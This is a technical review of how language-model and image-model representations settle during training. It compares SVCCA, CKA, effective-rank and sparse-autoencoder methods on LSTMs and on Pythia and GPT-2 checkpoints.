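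Kornblith and colleagues also observe that SVCCA and projection weighting both assume low-variance directions matter less. They show that linear CKA emphasises high-variance directions too, but takes the variance of both representations into account. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calls the low-variance directions that SVCCA removes "noise".

### Are the unsettled directions noise?

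The case for calling them noise rests on two experiments by Morcos and colleagues. In the first, they showed that many correlations with the final checkpoint kept changing after performance had levelled off, for image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and for LSTMs on both texts.

Morcos and colleagues then tested whether directions that settle early stay settled. They ran CCA between an early checkpoint and one halfway through training, and compared the 100 most correlated and 100 least correlated directions with the layer at other times. The most correlated directions remained stable, while the least correlated quickly lost their correlation. They concluded that the network learns what the task requires by about the middle of training, and that the remaining directions are probably noise.

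The stability of the top 100 directions is informative, but it partly follows from how the researchers chose them. They chose directions that were similar at the early checkpoint and the halfway point, so only the directions' behaviour at other times is new evidence. The late rise of the remaining correlations is even less informative, because drifting directions would show it too.

Morcos and colleagues' interpretation of the still-changing directions as noise depends on performance having levelled off. But performance here is an average over all tokens, so a change that affects very few of them may not show up. Deleting the unstable directions and measuring the effect on predictions would have tested the interpretation more directly, but they did not do this.

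Deleting directions did support a similar idea in an image classifier, where Raghu and colleagues kept 25 of 512 with little loss of accuracy. That network only had to separate ten classes, whereas a language model has to choose among thousands of words, many of them rare, so it may need many directions that matter only occasionally.

### A feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens

Suppose a feature fires with strength a on a fraction p of tokens and is silent on the rest. Its mean strength is pa and its mean squared strength is pa², so the variance it adds along its direction is

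$$pa^2 - (pa)^2 = p(1-p)a^2$$

A feature that fires on one in 10,000 tokens (p = 1/10,000) with strength 10 (a = 10) has a variance of about 0.01. A feature that fires on half of all tokens with strength 2 has a variance of 1. When the rare feature fires, it moves the activations five times as far as the common one does, but it contributes only about a hundredth as much variance.

A layer of 1,000 neurons might have 500 common features and 500 rare ones of this kind, all independent and in perpendicular directions. The common features contribute a total variance of 500 and the rare ones contribute 5. The common features therefore account for just over 99% of the variance, so a cut-off at 99% removes all the rare ones. About 5% of tokens activate at least one of the removed features.

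The formula in the SVCCA paper's appendix adds up singular values instead of variances. The common features then contribute 500 to the total and the rare ones 50, so the cut-off keeps 445 of the rare features and drops only 55.

Projection weighting keeps every feature but reduces the influence of the rare ones. If the directions are spread over the neurons in a similar way, the 500 rare features together receive 50/550 of the weight, or about 9%, and each one receives less than 0.02%. The table assumes that the common features have already settled while the rare ones still fire on entirely different tokens from those they will respond to at the end of training, and it ignores chance correlations.

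| Measure | Similarity to the final checkpoint |
|---|---|
| CCA, unweighted mean | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, cut-off on singular values | 0.53 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.91 |
| SVCCA, cut-off on variance | 1.00 |
| Linear CKA | 1.00 |

A researcher could therefore conclude that the layer has almost finished learning or that half of it is still unsettled, depending only on the measure. In a real network, features overlap rather than being perpendicular. A rare feature that overlaps with common ones may partly remain after the cut-off, but the common features will dominate the correlations along the remaining directions.

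Improving a single rare feature would also barely change overall performance. The usual training loss is the average of −log(probability of the correct word), and perplexity is the exponential of that average. If a feature lowers the loss by 2 on the tokens where it fires, it lowers the average by 0.0002, which would reduce a perplexity of 60 by about 0.01. Twenty such features would reduce it by about 0.24, which is hard to see on a plot of a whole training run. All 500 would reduce it by nearly 6, so a true plateau rules out large improvements in most of the rare features at once.

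Frequencies this low are common in language. Saphra and Lopez's training text contains 20,000 distinct words, so the average word accounts for one token in 20,000. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire almost 23,000 times in each pass through their text, which gives the model plenty of chances to learn it. In Penn Treebank, which has a little under a million training words, it would fire fewer than 100 times per pass and might well take longer to settle.

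This does not show that the unstable directions in Morcos and colleagues' LSTMs were rare features. A rare feature that had settled early would have had a high canonical correlation and could have appeared among the stable 100. A rare feature still being learned would look unstable, but so would a direction that merely drifts. Removing each direction and measuring the loss on the tokens where it is most active would help distinguish them.

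### Can the amount of data explain the reversal?

Saphra and Lopez trained their two-layer LSTM for 50 epochs on 227 million tokens of English Wikipedia. They quartered the learning rate whenever the loss on held-out text rose. They recorded the hidden states on test text after each epoch and used SVCCA to compare each layer's states with its final ones.

They suggested that the second layer settled first because their much larger training set gave the model enough data in the early epochs. In the earlier version of the paper, which Saphra reprinted in the thesis, they wrote that this was because the model fitted the larger dataset more accurately in fewer epochs. They did not test either explanation by training the same model on smaller samples of the text.

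The difference in scale is large. At 40 sequences of 35 tokens per update, one pass through the Wikipedia text takes about 162,000 updates. A run of 500 passes through Penn Treebank covers roughly 460 million tokens, about as many as two Wikipedia passes. When Saphra and Lopez took their first measurement after the start of training, their model had processed about as much text as a Penn Treebank model halfway through its run. If the first layer led only before that measurement, their plot would not show it.

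Data size could also matter because of repetition. A model that reads a small text 500 times has more opportunity to memorise it, and memorisation may affect the upper layers most. In a separate experiment, Morcos and colleagues compared image classifiers trained on correct labels with ones that had to memorise randomly shuffled labels. Early layers were as similar across the memorising networks as across the others, but later layers differed more across the memorising networks. If LSTMs behave the same way, their upper layers could keep changing on a small text after the lower layers had settled, though no one has shown that this happened on Penn Treebank.

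Depth is an equally plausible explanation. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the very top layers were an exception to the bottom-up order. The second layer of a two-layer LSTM is also its top layer and receives the training signal directly from the word predictions. Saphra and Lopez may therefore have found the same exception in a model without the middle layers needed to see the wider pattern.

The architecture also makes LSTM layers less likely to converge in a strict order than the layers of an image classifier. An LSTM's first layer receives word vectors that change during training, rather than a fixed image. It also receives its own hidden state from the previous token, so changes in its weights can build up over a sequence. The second layer's representations still shift when the first layer's do, but with only two layers this effect is small and the second layer's weights can more easily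 cancel it.

The LSTM results support a tendency for lower layers to converge before higher ones in models with three or more layers trained on small texts. They do not establish this order for every LSTM, though the one exception is a slight difference between two layers in a single setting. Training two-layer and five-layer models on both a small and a large text, with frequent early checkpoints, would show whether depth or text size explains the exception.

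### Part of speech before topic

Saphra and Lopez mainly wanted to find out when a language model acquires different kinds of linguistic information. They trained separate one-layer LSTMs, called taggers, to predict a property of the next word instead of the word itself. Some predicted its part of speech, such as noun or verb. Others predicted its semantic category or its topic, defined as which of 100 Wikipedia articles it came from.

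They then used SVCCA to compare each finished tagger with the language model after every epoch. They reasoned that a language model that encodes part of speech should resemble a model trained only to predict it. As a baseline, they also trained taggers on randomly shuffled labels. These taggers were still somewhat similar to the language model, probably because both networks process the same words.

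A perfect score of 1 is unrealistic in such a comparison, so Saphra and Lopez looked for a more useful ceiling. They compared their language model with the final state of another that had the same architecture and training text but different random starting weights. The similarity rose during training and peaked near 0.64, and they did not expect any tagger to score higher. This ceiling is only an empirical guide, and a higher score is mathematically possible.

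In the recurrent layers, the language model most resembled the tagger for broad parts of speech. It was less similar to the semantic taggers and least similar to the topic tagger. Similarity to the topic tagger took longest to stabilise, and although it rose during training, it stayed below similarity to the tagger with shuffled topic labels. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the model initially discards the wider context needed to identify a topic and later learns to retain more of it.

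*Language Models Learn POS First* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018), a shorter workshop paper, describes the timing more fully. It reports that the language model represents part of speech almost immediately and continues to improve until the first cut in the learning rate. Similarity to the part-of-speech tagger then falls slightly and levels off, while similarity to the topic tagger keeps rising.

They also measured how concentrated each gradient x was in a few entries, using the ratio ‖x‖₂/‖x‖₁. Gradients for frequent function words, such as pronouns and prepositions, were highly concentrated early on and soon stabilised. Gradients for frequent content words, such as nouns and verbs, kept becoming more concentrated throughout training. Function words give strong clues to grammar and content words give clues to topic, so this fits the order the taggers suggested.

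In the first recurrent layer, the language model's similarity to every tagger fell early in training before it recovered. In the layer of word vectors below it, similarity declined over time. Saphra and Lopez propose that all the networks first learn simple properties of the input words that help with any language task, and that the language model then replaces these with representations suited to predicting words. They also mention a possible link to the information bottleneck theory, which holds that networks first absorb information about their input and later compress it. Saphra describes that theory as controversial, but the early fall in similarity does not depend on the theory being correct.

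This detour might help explain the layer order. If the first layer has to undo an early representation before it builds its final one, it could settle later than the layer above. The timing of the fall is compatible with this, but Saphra and Lopez did not test the connection.

Saphra and Lopez also compared the SVCCA scores with the results of diagnostic classifiers, which are small networks that try to predict a property, such as part of speech, directly from a layer's activations. The classifiers' results stayed fairly stable during training, even as the SVCCA scores changed. Saphra and Lopez took this as evidence that the classifiers were not sensitive enough. Another possibility is that the layer had already acquired much of the information by the end of the first epoch, and that later training mainly changed how the layer organised it.

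The ranking of the properties also depends on the tagging task. When the taggers labelled the current word instead of the next one, broad part of speech no longer led consistently, and a finer set of part-of-speech tags matched most closely. Differences between the taggers affect the ranking too. The topic tagger identified the right article for the next word only 36% of the time, while the broad part-of-speech tagger, which had far fewer categories to choose from, was right 50% of the time. The changes in each curve over time are therefore better evidence than the gaps between curves.

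*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) supports a related order, in which models rely on short contexts before longer ones. It compares the predictions of more than 1,400 language model checkpoints with n-gram probabilities, which estimate a word from the n − 1 words before it. As training continued, the predictions came to match n-gram probabilities for increasing values of n. The study does not measure part of speech or topic inside the models.

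Saphra and Lopez expected their model to learn part of speech before topic, partly because earlier studies had located part of speech in lower layers, which Raghu and colleagues had found to settle sooner. In Saphra and Lopez's model, the lower layer settled slightly later than the upper one, but the model still learned part of speech before topic, even within a single layer. A model can therefore learn properties in a different order from the one in which its layers settle, and an average over a whole layer combines properties that develop at different times.

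## Transformers measured layer by layer

Some evidence suggests that transformers converge from the bottom up. In the Pythia models, lower layers come to resemble their final state sooner than upper layers. But most of the evidence comes from that one model family, and in one study of a vision transformer, which classifies images, features in the deeper layers stabilised first. How much these results show about the order of learning depends on the architecture and the measure.

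### What the residual stream changes

A transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. In the usual design, each part adds its output to the residual stream:

$$x' = x_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(x_{\ell-1}), \qquad x_\ell = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

A researcher can therefore compare the whole stream after a layer, x_ℓ, or only what the layer writes, which is the two added terms.

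The residual stream changes gradually with depth because each layer adds to it. If every layer wrote a vector of the same length, perpendicular to all earlier ones, the stream after 11 writes would have a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the stream after 10. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that many pairs of layers have high CKA early in training and that the layers later separate into distinct blocks.

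The stream can also look settled when the latest write is not. If nine of ten such writes have reached their final form, but the tenth still has a cosine of 0 with its own, the stream has a cosine of 0.9 with its final state. The stream and the writes can also look quite different in real models. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found that the outputs of attention and the MLP kept much of the original variety in the activations, and that this variety dropped markedly once the residual connection had added them to the stream.

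In a plain network, shifts accumulate from layer to layer, so lower layers tend to converge first. This tendency is weaker in a transformer because each layer adds its output to a residual stream, where the settled part accumulates along with the shifts. If every layer's output has a cosine of 0.9 with its value at the end of training, so does the stream at every depth. Some of the tendency remains because each layer reads the stream, so its input keeps changing until the outputs of the layers below it settle.

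### Why CKA replaced CCA

The 2017 and 2018 studies relied on CCA, whereas transformer studies more often use CKA, mainly because CCA becomes uninformative when a layer has more dimensions than there are examples. This happens easily in wide transformers. On 1,000 tokens from Pythia-2.8B, whose residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, CCA would normally find perfect correlations even between a trained layer and an untrained one. Reducing the chance-level mean squared correlation to 0.01 would take about 256,000 independent tokens, and tokens from the same text are not independent. CKA avoids the problem because it compares the activations as they are, without choosing weights to maximise a correlation.

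CKA also did better than SVCCA in a practical test. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) compares five GPT-2 small models trained from different random starts and counts how often a layer in one model most resembles the layer at the same depth in another. CKA matched the correct layer 69% of the time and SVCCA 50%. For GPT-2 medium, the figures were 61% and 44%.

CKA's emphasis on high-variance directions is easiest to see when we write it in terms of principal directions, the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activity varies most. Let λ_i be the variance along the i-th direction, and let u_i be the pattern of values along it over all the inputs, scaled to length 1. Then

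$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \lambda'_j \,\langle u_i, u'_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j'^2}}$$

CKA weights each pair of patterns by the product of their variances, so the strongest directions dominate the score. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) point out this sensitivity in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* and find that a single direction accounts for a disproportionate share of the variance in transformers. A layer might have one direction that holds 50% of the variance and 100 weaker ones that hold 0.5% each. If training replaced all 100 weaker patterns with unrelated ones, CKA would still be 0.99, but the mean canonical correlation would be about 0.01.

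A high CKA score can also occur without learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 language models with one another on 800 problems. Untrained models had a mean pairwise CKA of 0.864, against 0.612 for trained ones. Although these comparisons are between models, they make the score at step zero as important for transformers as it was for the image classifiers.

### The order of layers in Pythia

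The most direct test comes from *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024). It measured what the attention and MLP parts of each layer add to the residual stream, and used CKA to compare these outputs at each checkpoint with those at the final one. It covered five Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and 6 to 32 layers. The checkpoints were taken at step 0, at powers of two up to 512, at steps 1,000 and 3,000, and then every 10,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000. The input text was the last batch of training data.

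Earlier layers converged faster at every model size. This result comes from plotted curves, with no estimate of when each layer settled. Larger models also converged faster overall, because more of their later layers converged quickly, as the early ones did. In smaller models, many layers reached their final state only towards the end of training, and Pythia-160M's last layer reorganised late.

At 20% of training, the average CKA in the 2.8B model was 0.8 for MLP writes and 0.7 for attention writes, compared with around 0.5 in the 70M and 160M models. Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe nearly all layers of the larger models as stable by this point, which seems generous. A random walk with a learning rate that follows a cosine decay to zero would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to its endpoint after 20% of the steps. That figure isn't a direct benchmark because it describes weights rather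 than the CKA of activations, but it shows that 0.7 is not a high score for that stage.

The models also differ in peak learning rate, which is 0.001 for the 70M model and 0.00016 for the 2.8B model, so some of the late movement in small models may come from larger updates. Comparing layers within one model avoids this problem, so the finding about layer order is more reliable than the finding about size.

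*ITDA* supports the same order with a different measure. It builds a dictionary for each layer from that layer's activations. As it goes through a text, it approximates each activation using a few already in the dictionary. If the error exceeds a fixed threshold, it adds the activation to the dictionary, labelled with its prompt and token. The similarity between two checkpoints is the number of labels their dictionaries share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two dictionaries of 1,000 entries with 900 in common would score 0.82.

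The test covered Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M at intervals of 10,000 steps, excluding each model's final layer. During the final third of training, the first two layers reached a similarity of about 1 with the last checkpoint. No other layer converged before the end, and at the second-to-last measurement each successive layer had a lower score. *ITDA* therefore supports the order in which Diehl Martinez and colleagues found that layers converge, but suggests that they settle much later. Its measure is strict in one respect, since a small change in error can push an activation across the threshold. It also responds to changes in the overall size of the activations, which CKA ignores.

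Skean and colleagues found a less regular pattern in Pythia-410M. They tracked how varied the activations are within a prompt, how sharply the residual stream turns from one token to the next, and how little it changes when the text is slightly altered. The earliest layers changed very little after the initial phase of training, while the middle layers changed most. This fits the claim that the bottom layers settle early, but not the claim that layers settle in order from bottom to top. These measures summarise a layer's geometry without comparing it with the layer's final state, so a layer could keep the same variety and curvature while the information it carries changed.

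Measuring weights avoids some of the problem of inherited movement, and two such measurements also suggest that lower layers settle first. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), the first layer's attention weights approached their final values before those of later layers under both training curricula tested. *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tracks the spread of attention weights in a 12-layer GPT-2 trained from scratch. The spread grew rapidly in the shallow layers within the first few thousand steps and settled more slowly in the deeper ones. This second result is weaker evidence, because individual weights can keep changing while their spread stays constant.

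The two ends of the model behave differently from the layers between them. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compares the vectors that represent input tokens with those that turn the final stream into next-token predictions. In Pythia-1B, the output vectors' cosine similarity to their starting values fell to about 0.79 by the first checkpoint after initialisation, while the input vectors' fell only to 0.92. The output vectors also changed faster early in training in OLMo-7B, a model from another family with public checkpoints. The paper attributes this to stronger gradients at the output. These results don't show which end finished changing first, though the rapid early change could mean that the output vectors settled early.

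Researchers have done little testing of the order in which OLMo's layers converge, so the claim that transformers converge from the bottom up depends mainly on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on one body of text. In these models, the evidence that the lowest layers settle early is reasonably consistent, but the order of the middle and upper layers is less certain.

### Effective rank and the three phases of training

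Researchers have measured OLMo more thoroughly in another way, by asking how many dimensions its representations use. If p_i is the share of a layer's variance along its i-th principal direction, the effective rank is

$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective rank is 100 when 100 directions share the variance equally, but only 20 when one direction holds half of the variance and 100 others share the rest equally.

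Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, applied this measure to OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and to Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion. For their main results, they took the final layer's activation at the last token of each of 15,000 web texts. The training loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank went through three phases:

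- **Warmup.** While the learning rate is rising to its peak, the representations collapse onto a few dominant directions. Text generated by OLMo-2-7B at step 1,000 consists largely of repeated phrases.
- **Entropy-seeking.** The effective rank then grows two- to threefold. The Pythia models' predictions increasingly match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data, and this match peaks towards the end of the phase.
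- **Compression-seeking.** Variance becomes concentrated in the dominant directions again and the effective rank falls. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, occurs here.

The 7B model may go through further rounds of expansion and compression late in training. Li and colleagues found the same three phases in the intermediate layers.

Rotation and uniform scaling leave effective rank unchanged, so neither can explain the late fall. A layer whose effective rank is still falling has not reached its final geometry. It may still have settled by the looser standard of CCA, which is unaffected by uneven stretching.

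CKA can miss such a change too. Suppose that in the layer above, with an effective rank of 20, the dominant direction's share grows from 50% to 80% while every pattern over the inputs stays the same. The effective rank falls to about 4, but CKA between the two states is 0.997 and every canonical correlation is 1. Effective rank can also miss a change that remains to be made in the layer's content. If it falls, rises and falls again, it can pass through its final value long before the end of training, when the content is still quite different from its final state.

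The phases are hard to reconcile with the idea that the lower layers are completely fixed early on. But they don't contradict Skean and colleagues' finding that the earliest layers soon change very little, because Skean and colleagues measured variety among the tokens of one prompt, while Li and colleagues measured variety across many texts.

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model trained to classify inputs. The phases appeared only when some classes were more common than others and the model had fewer feature dimensions than classes. The common classes then separated first and the rare ones later, when the model had to reuse occupied directions. If either condition was missing, the representation expanded and levelled off. Language models meet both conditions, since word frequencies are very uneven and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions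 in the residual stream. If the same mechanism operates there, rare features would be among the last to settle.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the strongest directions hold the useful information. They removed or kept selected directions and measured accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, each with four possible answers.

| Model | Unaltered | Without the top 10 directions | With only the top 10 |
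|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 |

The model could do this task almost as well without the directions that most influence CKA. This weakens the case for treating low-variance directions as noise, as SVCCA does and as Morcos and colleagues suggested for the directions that settle late. A high CKA score early in training may also be weak evidence about the directions that carry most of the model's knowledge.

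Local structure may settle before the overall geometry does. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found the ten nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 tokens in a Pythia model and in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. By step 5,000, about 4% of the way through training, Pythia's neighbourhoods matched those of the finished Mamba model about as well as they did at the end. Pythia's global geometry stabilised significantly later. Comparing Pythia with a fixed outside model avoids the guaranteed final score of 1 that comes from comparing a model with its own final state, but it misses changes in neighbours that the two models never share.

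*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that the early collapse in effective rank runs from the last layer to the first in all 32 combinations of eight tasks and four model sizes. In a four-layer model on one task, the effective rank at the lowest point was 8.2 in the first layer and 1.7 in the last. These figures show that the last layer collapsed furthest, but not that it collapsed first. The last layer also stayed compressed after the model had learned the task, while the middle layers recovered and reorganised, which is better evidence of timing.

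Diehl Martinez and colleagues looked for a link between convergence and the effective rank of the weights that write to the residual stream, measured as a fraction of its maximum. They counted a layer as converging early if its CKA reached a low threshold, 0.45, within the first 10% of training. They then measured how well early convergence matched a high effective rank, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

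| Pythia model | Layers | Attention weights | MLP weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 160M | 12 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 410M | 24 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 0.73 | 0.11 |

The link between effective rank and convergence is strong for attention, but depth could account for much of it, because in the smaller models the later layers both lose effective rank during training and converge late. Diehl Martinez and colleagues call the link purely correlational, and propose raising the effective rank of a layer's weights to see whether the layer converges sooner.

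### Do features stay in the same layer?

All these comparisons assume that a layer keeps the same role throughout training. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, tested this by following individual features across layers as well as over time. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs, and a second one on a smaller dataset of ten broad classes. For each combination of epoch and layer they studied, they trained an SAE on only the CLS token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole image for classification.

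Järve and colleagues looked for each feature at other epochs and layers in two ways. They applied the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that originally found the feature to the activations there, and they searched the SAE trained at that epoch and layer for the best match. Each method gave a rank correlation between firing patterns, and they kept the higher one. The first method can miss a feature whose direction has changed, and the second fails if the new SAE did not learn the feature.

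The researchers defined a feature's position as the average of the layers where it was detectable, weighted towards those with higher similarity. They counted a feature as migrating if it was concentrated in a few layers and its position moved by more than one layer over its lifetime. Most migration happened early in training and was towards the input. In the regions with the strongest movement, features shifted by an average of about 2.5 layers. Movement towards deeper layers was rare, involving at most 4% of the features from any one epoch and layer.

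Features that migrate towards the input complicate the claim that layers converge from the bottom up. If a feature first appears in an upper layer and a lower layer acquires it later, the lower layer had not converged when the feature appeared. Järve and colleagues also found that deeper layers had more stable features and reached that state earlier. They call a feature *stable* if it stays near one layer, whereas the Pythia studies measure whether a whole layer resembles its final state, so both results can be true.

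The training method may also have produced some of this order. Järve and colleagues used layer-wise learning-rate decay with a factor of 0.75, which normally gives each layer 0.75 times the learning rate of the layer above. In a 12-layer model, the lowest layer's learning rate would then be about 4% of the highest layer's, so the lowest layer could well take longer to settle. Repeating the experiment with equal learning rates would test this explanation.

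The layers of one language model may also have kept changing until late in training. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) tracks how OLMo-2-7B represents questions about people mentioned in a text, using ten checkpoints from 5 billion tokens to the released model. At first, the representation depended on which person the question named. Early in training, it came to depend on the order in which the text mentioned the people, but how this dependence varied across layers settled only late.

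Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, studied features across training steps, layers and model sizes in Pythia. They took activations at the last token of each of 26,074 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Their sparse autoencoder had 512 features, of which 211 ever fired, and allowed only one to be active per question. They used a language model to label the features and kept those whose labels reliably predicted when they fired.

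The time comparison used a sparse autoencoder trained on the last checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied to 24 earlier ones. Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active at the end. But the share fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000. Physics and mathematics features appeared from the first steps, while history and biology features were absent until about step 10,000.

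These curves could make concepts seem to emerge later than the model learned them, for two reasons. An SAE trained on the final checkpoint detects features in their final directions, so it can miss one that already activates on the right questions but points in a different direction. The SAE is also limited to one active feature, so if the activations for different questions are nearly alike, as they would be during the warmup collapse, it will select the same few features every time. A change in feature directions could also explain the temporary dip.

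In Pythia-12B, features from the SAEs trained on layers 0 and 2 were highly active near the input, faded in the middle layers and partly returned near the output. Features from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly close to their own layers. Because the same direction can be active at both ends of the residual stream and much less active in between, it is hard to assign a feature to a single layer. The comparison is across layers at a fixed point in training, so it doesn't show features migrating during training.

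To compare model sizes, Sawmya and colleagues fitted a rotation from each smaller model's activations to those of the 12B model. Models below 200 million parameters activated fewer than 5% of the concepts, while the 410M model activated about 95%. The researchers interpret the jump as evidence that storing these concepts requires a minimum capacity. But the test only detects concepts that a rotation can line up with the 12B model's features, and a smaller model might represent the same concepts in a different arrangement. Training a separate SAE on each model or checkpoint and matching features by what activates them would help distinguish a missing concept from one represented in another direction.

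## Sparse autoencoders followed through Pythia and GPT-2 training

To follow features whose directions change, Xu and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of dozens of checkpoints and traced every feature from one checkpoint to the next. In their study (December 2024, revised 2025), they report that feature directions keep drifting after the features' meanings have settled.

There is good evidence that the directions in these SAEs moved a long way during training. It is less clear how much of that movement happened after a feature's meaning was fixed, or how much came from changes in the model rather than from retraining the SAEs.

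### SAE-Track

SAE-Track trains a series of SAEs, one for each checkpoint. The first SAE starts from random weights and trains on activations from the first checkpoint. Each later SAE starts from the previous SAE's final weights and trains briefly on activations from the next checkpoint. Feature 61,632 at one checkpoint therefore starts as feature 61,632 from the previous checkpoint, and the researchers treat the two as the same feature.

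Stecher and colleagues train a fresh SAE at every checkpoint, but two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts can learn different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the share of unstable features fell early and then levelled off above zero in SAEs trained on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens from GPT-2. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), after 1 billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable across random starts in SAEs that could use 64 features at once, 56% in SAEs that could use 128, and close to zero in SAEs that could use 256. A researcher who trains fresh SAEs could mistake this variation for a change in the model. Starting each SAE from the previous one avoids that mistake, but it also makes SAEs at neighbouring checkpoints alike by design.

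Xu and colleagues applied SAE-Track to the residual stream of five models. Three were Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, a large text collection. The other two were GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers had retrained on web text, saving checkpoints frequently.

| Model | Layers | Where the SAEs read the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | Before layer 4 |
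| Pythia-410M | 24 | Before layer 4 (main results); also layers 8, 12, 16 and 20 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | Before layer 3 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | Before layer 5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | Before layer 6 |

The results were broadly similar across models and layers, with one exception in GPT-2 small. The researchers did not compare when features settled in different layers, so the study does not test bottom-up convergence.

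Pythia's first 11 checkpoints cover steps 0 to 512, and the rest are 1,000 steps apart. For Pythia-410M, Xu and colleagues used every checkpoint up to step 23,000 and then one every 5,000 steps. The printed schedule stops at step 138,000, but the results also include an SAE for the final checkpoint at step 143,000. The first SAE trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each and all later ones on 15 million each. In total, the 57 SAEs in the printed schedule used about 1.1 billion tokens. Training each on 300 million would have taken 17 billion.

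The last SAE in the chain and one trained from scratch on the final checkpoint had similar reconstruction error and similar numbers of active features. These measures do not show whether the individual features in the two SAEs point in the same directions.

Xu and colleagues justify the chain with their continuity theorem, which limits how far one training step can move the activations to ηLG. But neighbouring SAEs are up to 5,000 steps apart. If each step moves an activation vector by at most 0.1% of its length, 1,000 steps could still move it by its whole length. The proof also assumes that each update is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, whereas Pythia was trained with Adam, which rescales the gradient. Even after a small change in the activations, an SAE could learn different directions, because many sets of features can reconstruct the same activations about equally well.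 Xu and colleagues accept that real training may depart from the theorem's assumptions, and they give widely spaced checkpoints as one reason early features are hard to track.

### Token-level and concept-level features

Xu and colleagues divide features into two kinds by the text that activates them. A token-level feature responds mainly to one token, such as "century". A concept-level feature responds to several tokens with related meanings. For example, "authentication" and "getRole()" might both activate a feature for user authentication. Some features fall in between, such as one that responds to "utilize", "utilized" and "utilizing". The researchers call these weak concept-level features and suggest that the two kinds are ends of a spectrum.

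The paper describes three phases of training. At initialisation, the SAE finds token-level features alongside many noisy ones that respond to no recognisable pattern. In the second phase, concept-level features appear and the noisy features decline. In the third, the token-level and concept-level features both settle into a form that people can interpret.

Individual features follow one of three patterns. In *maintaining*, a token-level feature keeps responding to the same token. In *shifting*, a token-level feature changes to a different token or becomes a concept-level feature. In *grouping*, a noisy feature becomes a token-level or concept-level feature. The table gives examples from Pythia-410M.

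| Pattern | Step 0 | Steps 5,000 to 11,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining | "information" | "information" | "information" |
| Shifting to another token | "ignorance" | "Function" in code, "graisse" in French | "Function" in code |
| Shifting to a concept | "Cataldo", "Catalonia" | "Catalan", "Louisianans" | Spanish names such as Luis and Fernando |
| Grouping into a token | Unrelated text | Unrelated text | "BMRP" |
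| Grouping into a concept | "infrastructure", "Kim" | "compelling", "uneasy", "KM" | "compelling", "credible", "serious" |

The feature that moved from "ignorance" to "Function" counts as one feature only because it kept its number. Its firing pattern changed completely, so its change in direction is not an example of drift while meaning stays fixed. Only maintained features, and other features after their last change of meaning, can be examples of that.

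Even a maintained feature can change. One feature kept the token "firm" throughout training but narrowed to one meaning. At step 0, it responded to the word in all its senses, including "issued a firm threat" and "landscape design firm". Between steps 5,000 and 11,000, its strongest examples were mostly about companies but still included a firm mattress. By the end of training, they were all about companies.

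Xu and colleagues sorted a random sample of 256 features into these patterns. They excluded features that fired extremely rarely, extremely weakly or not at all, reasoning that such features mean little. This is a reasonable way to remove noise, but it could also remove rare, meaningful features, which may be among the last to form.

The project *sparse features through time* matched SAE features across the checkpoints of a small model and also found simple features early and more complex ones later. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders and likewise reports that more complex patterns emerge later.

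The token-level features at step 0 are not evidence that the model learns such features early, because it has not learned anything yet. Even an untrained transformer gives each token its own input vector, so occurrences of the same token produce similar activations. *dataset sensitivity in feature matching and a hypothesis on 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that the single-token features found in random transformers describe the dataset more than the model.

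### The progress measure

To find out whether features form suddenly or gradually, Xu and colleagues designed a progress measure. For each feature i, they found the 25 token positions that activated it most strongly at the final checkpoint. They then fed the same text to earlier checkpoints and recorded the model's activations at those positions. If A_i(t) is this set of activations at checkpoint t, and A_random is a set taken from random positions, the measure is

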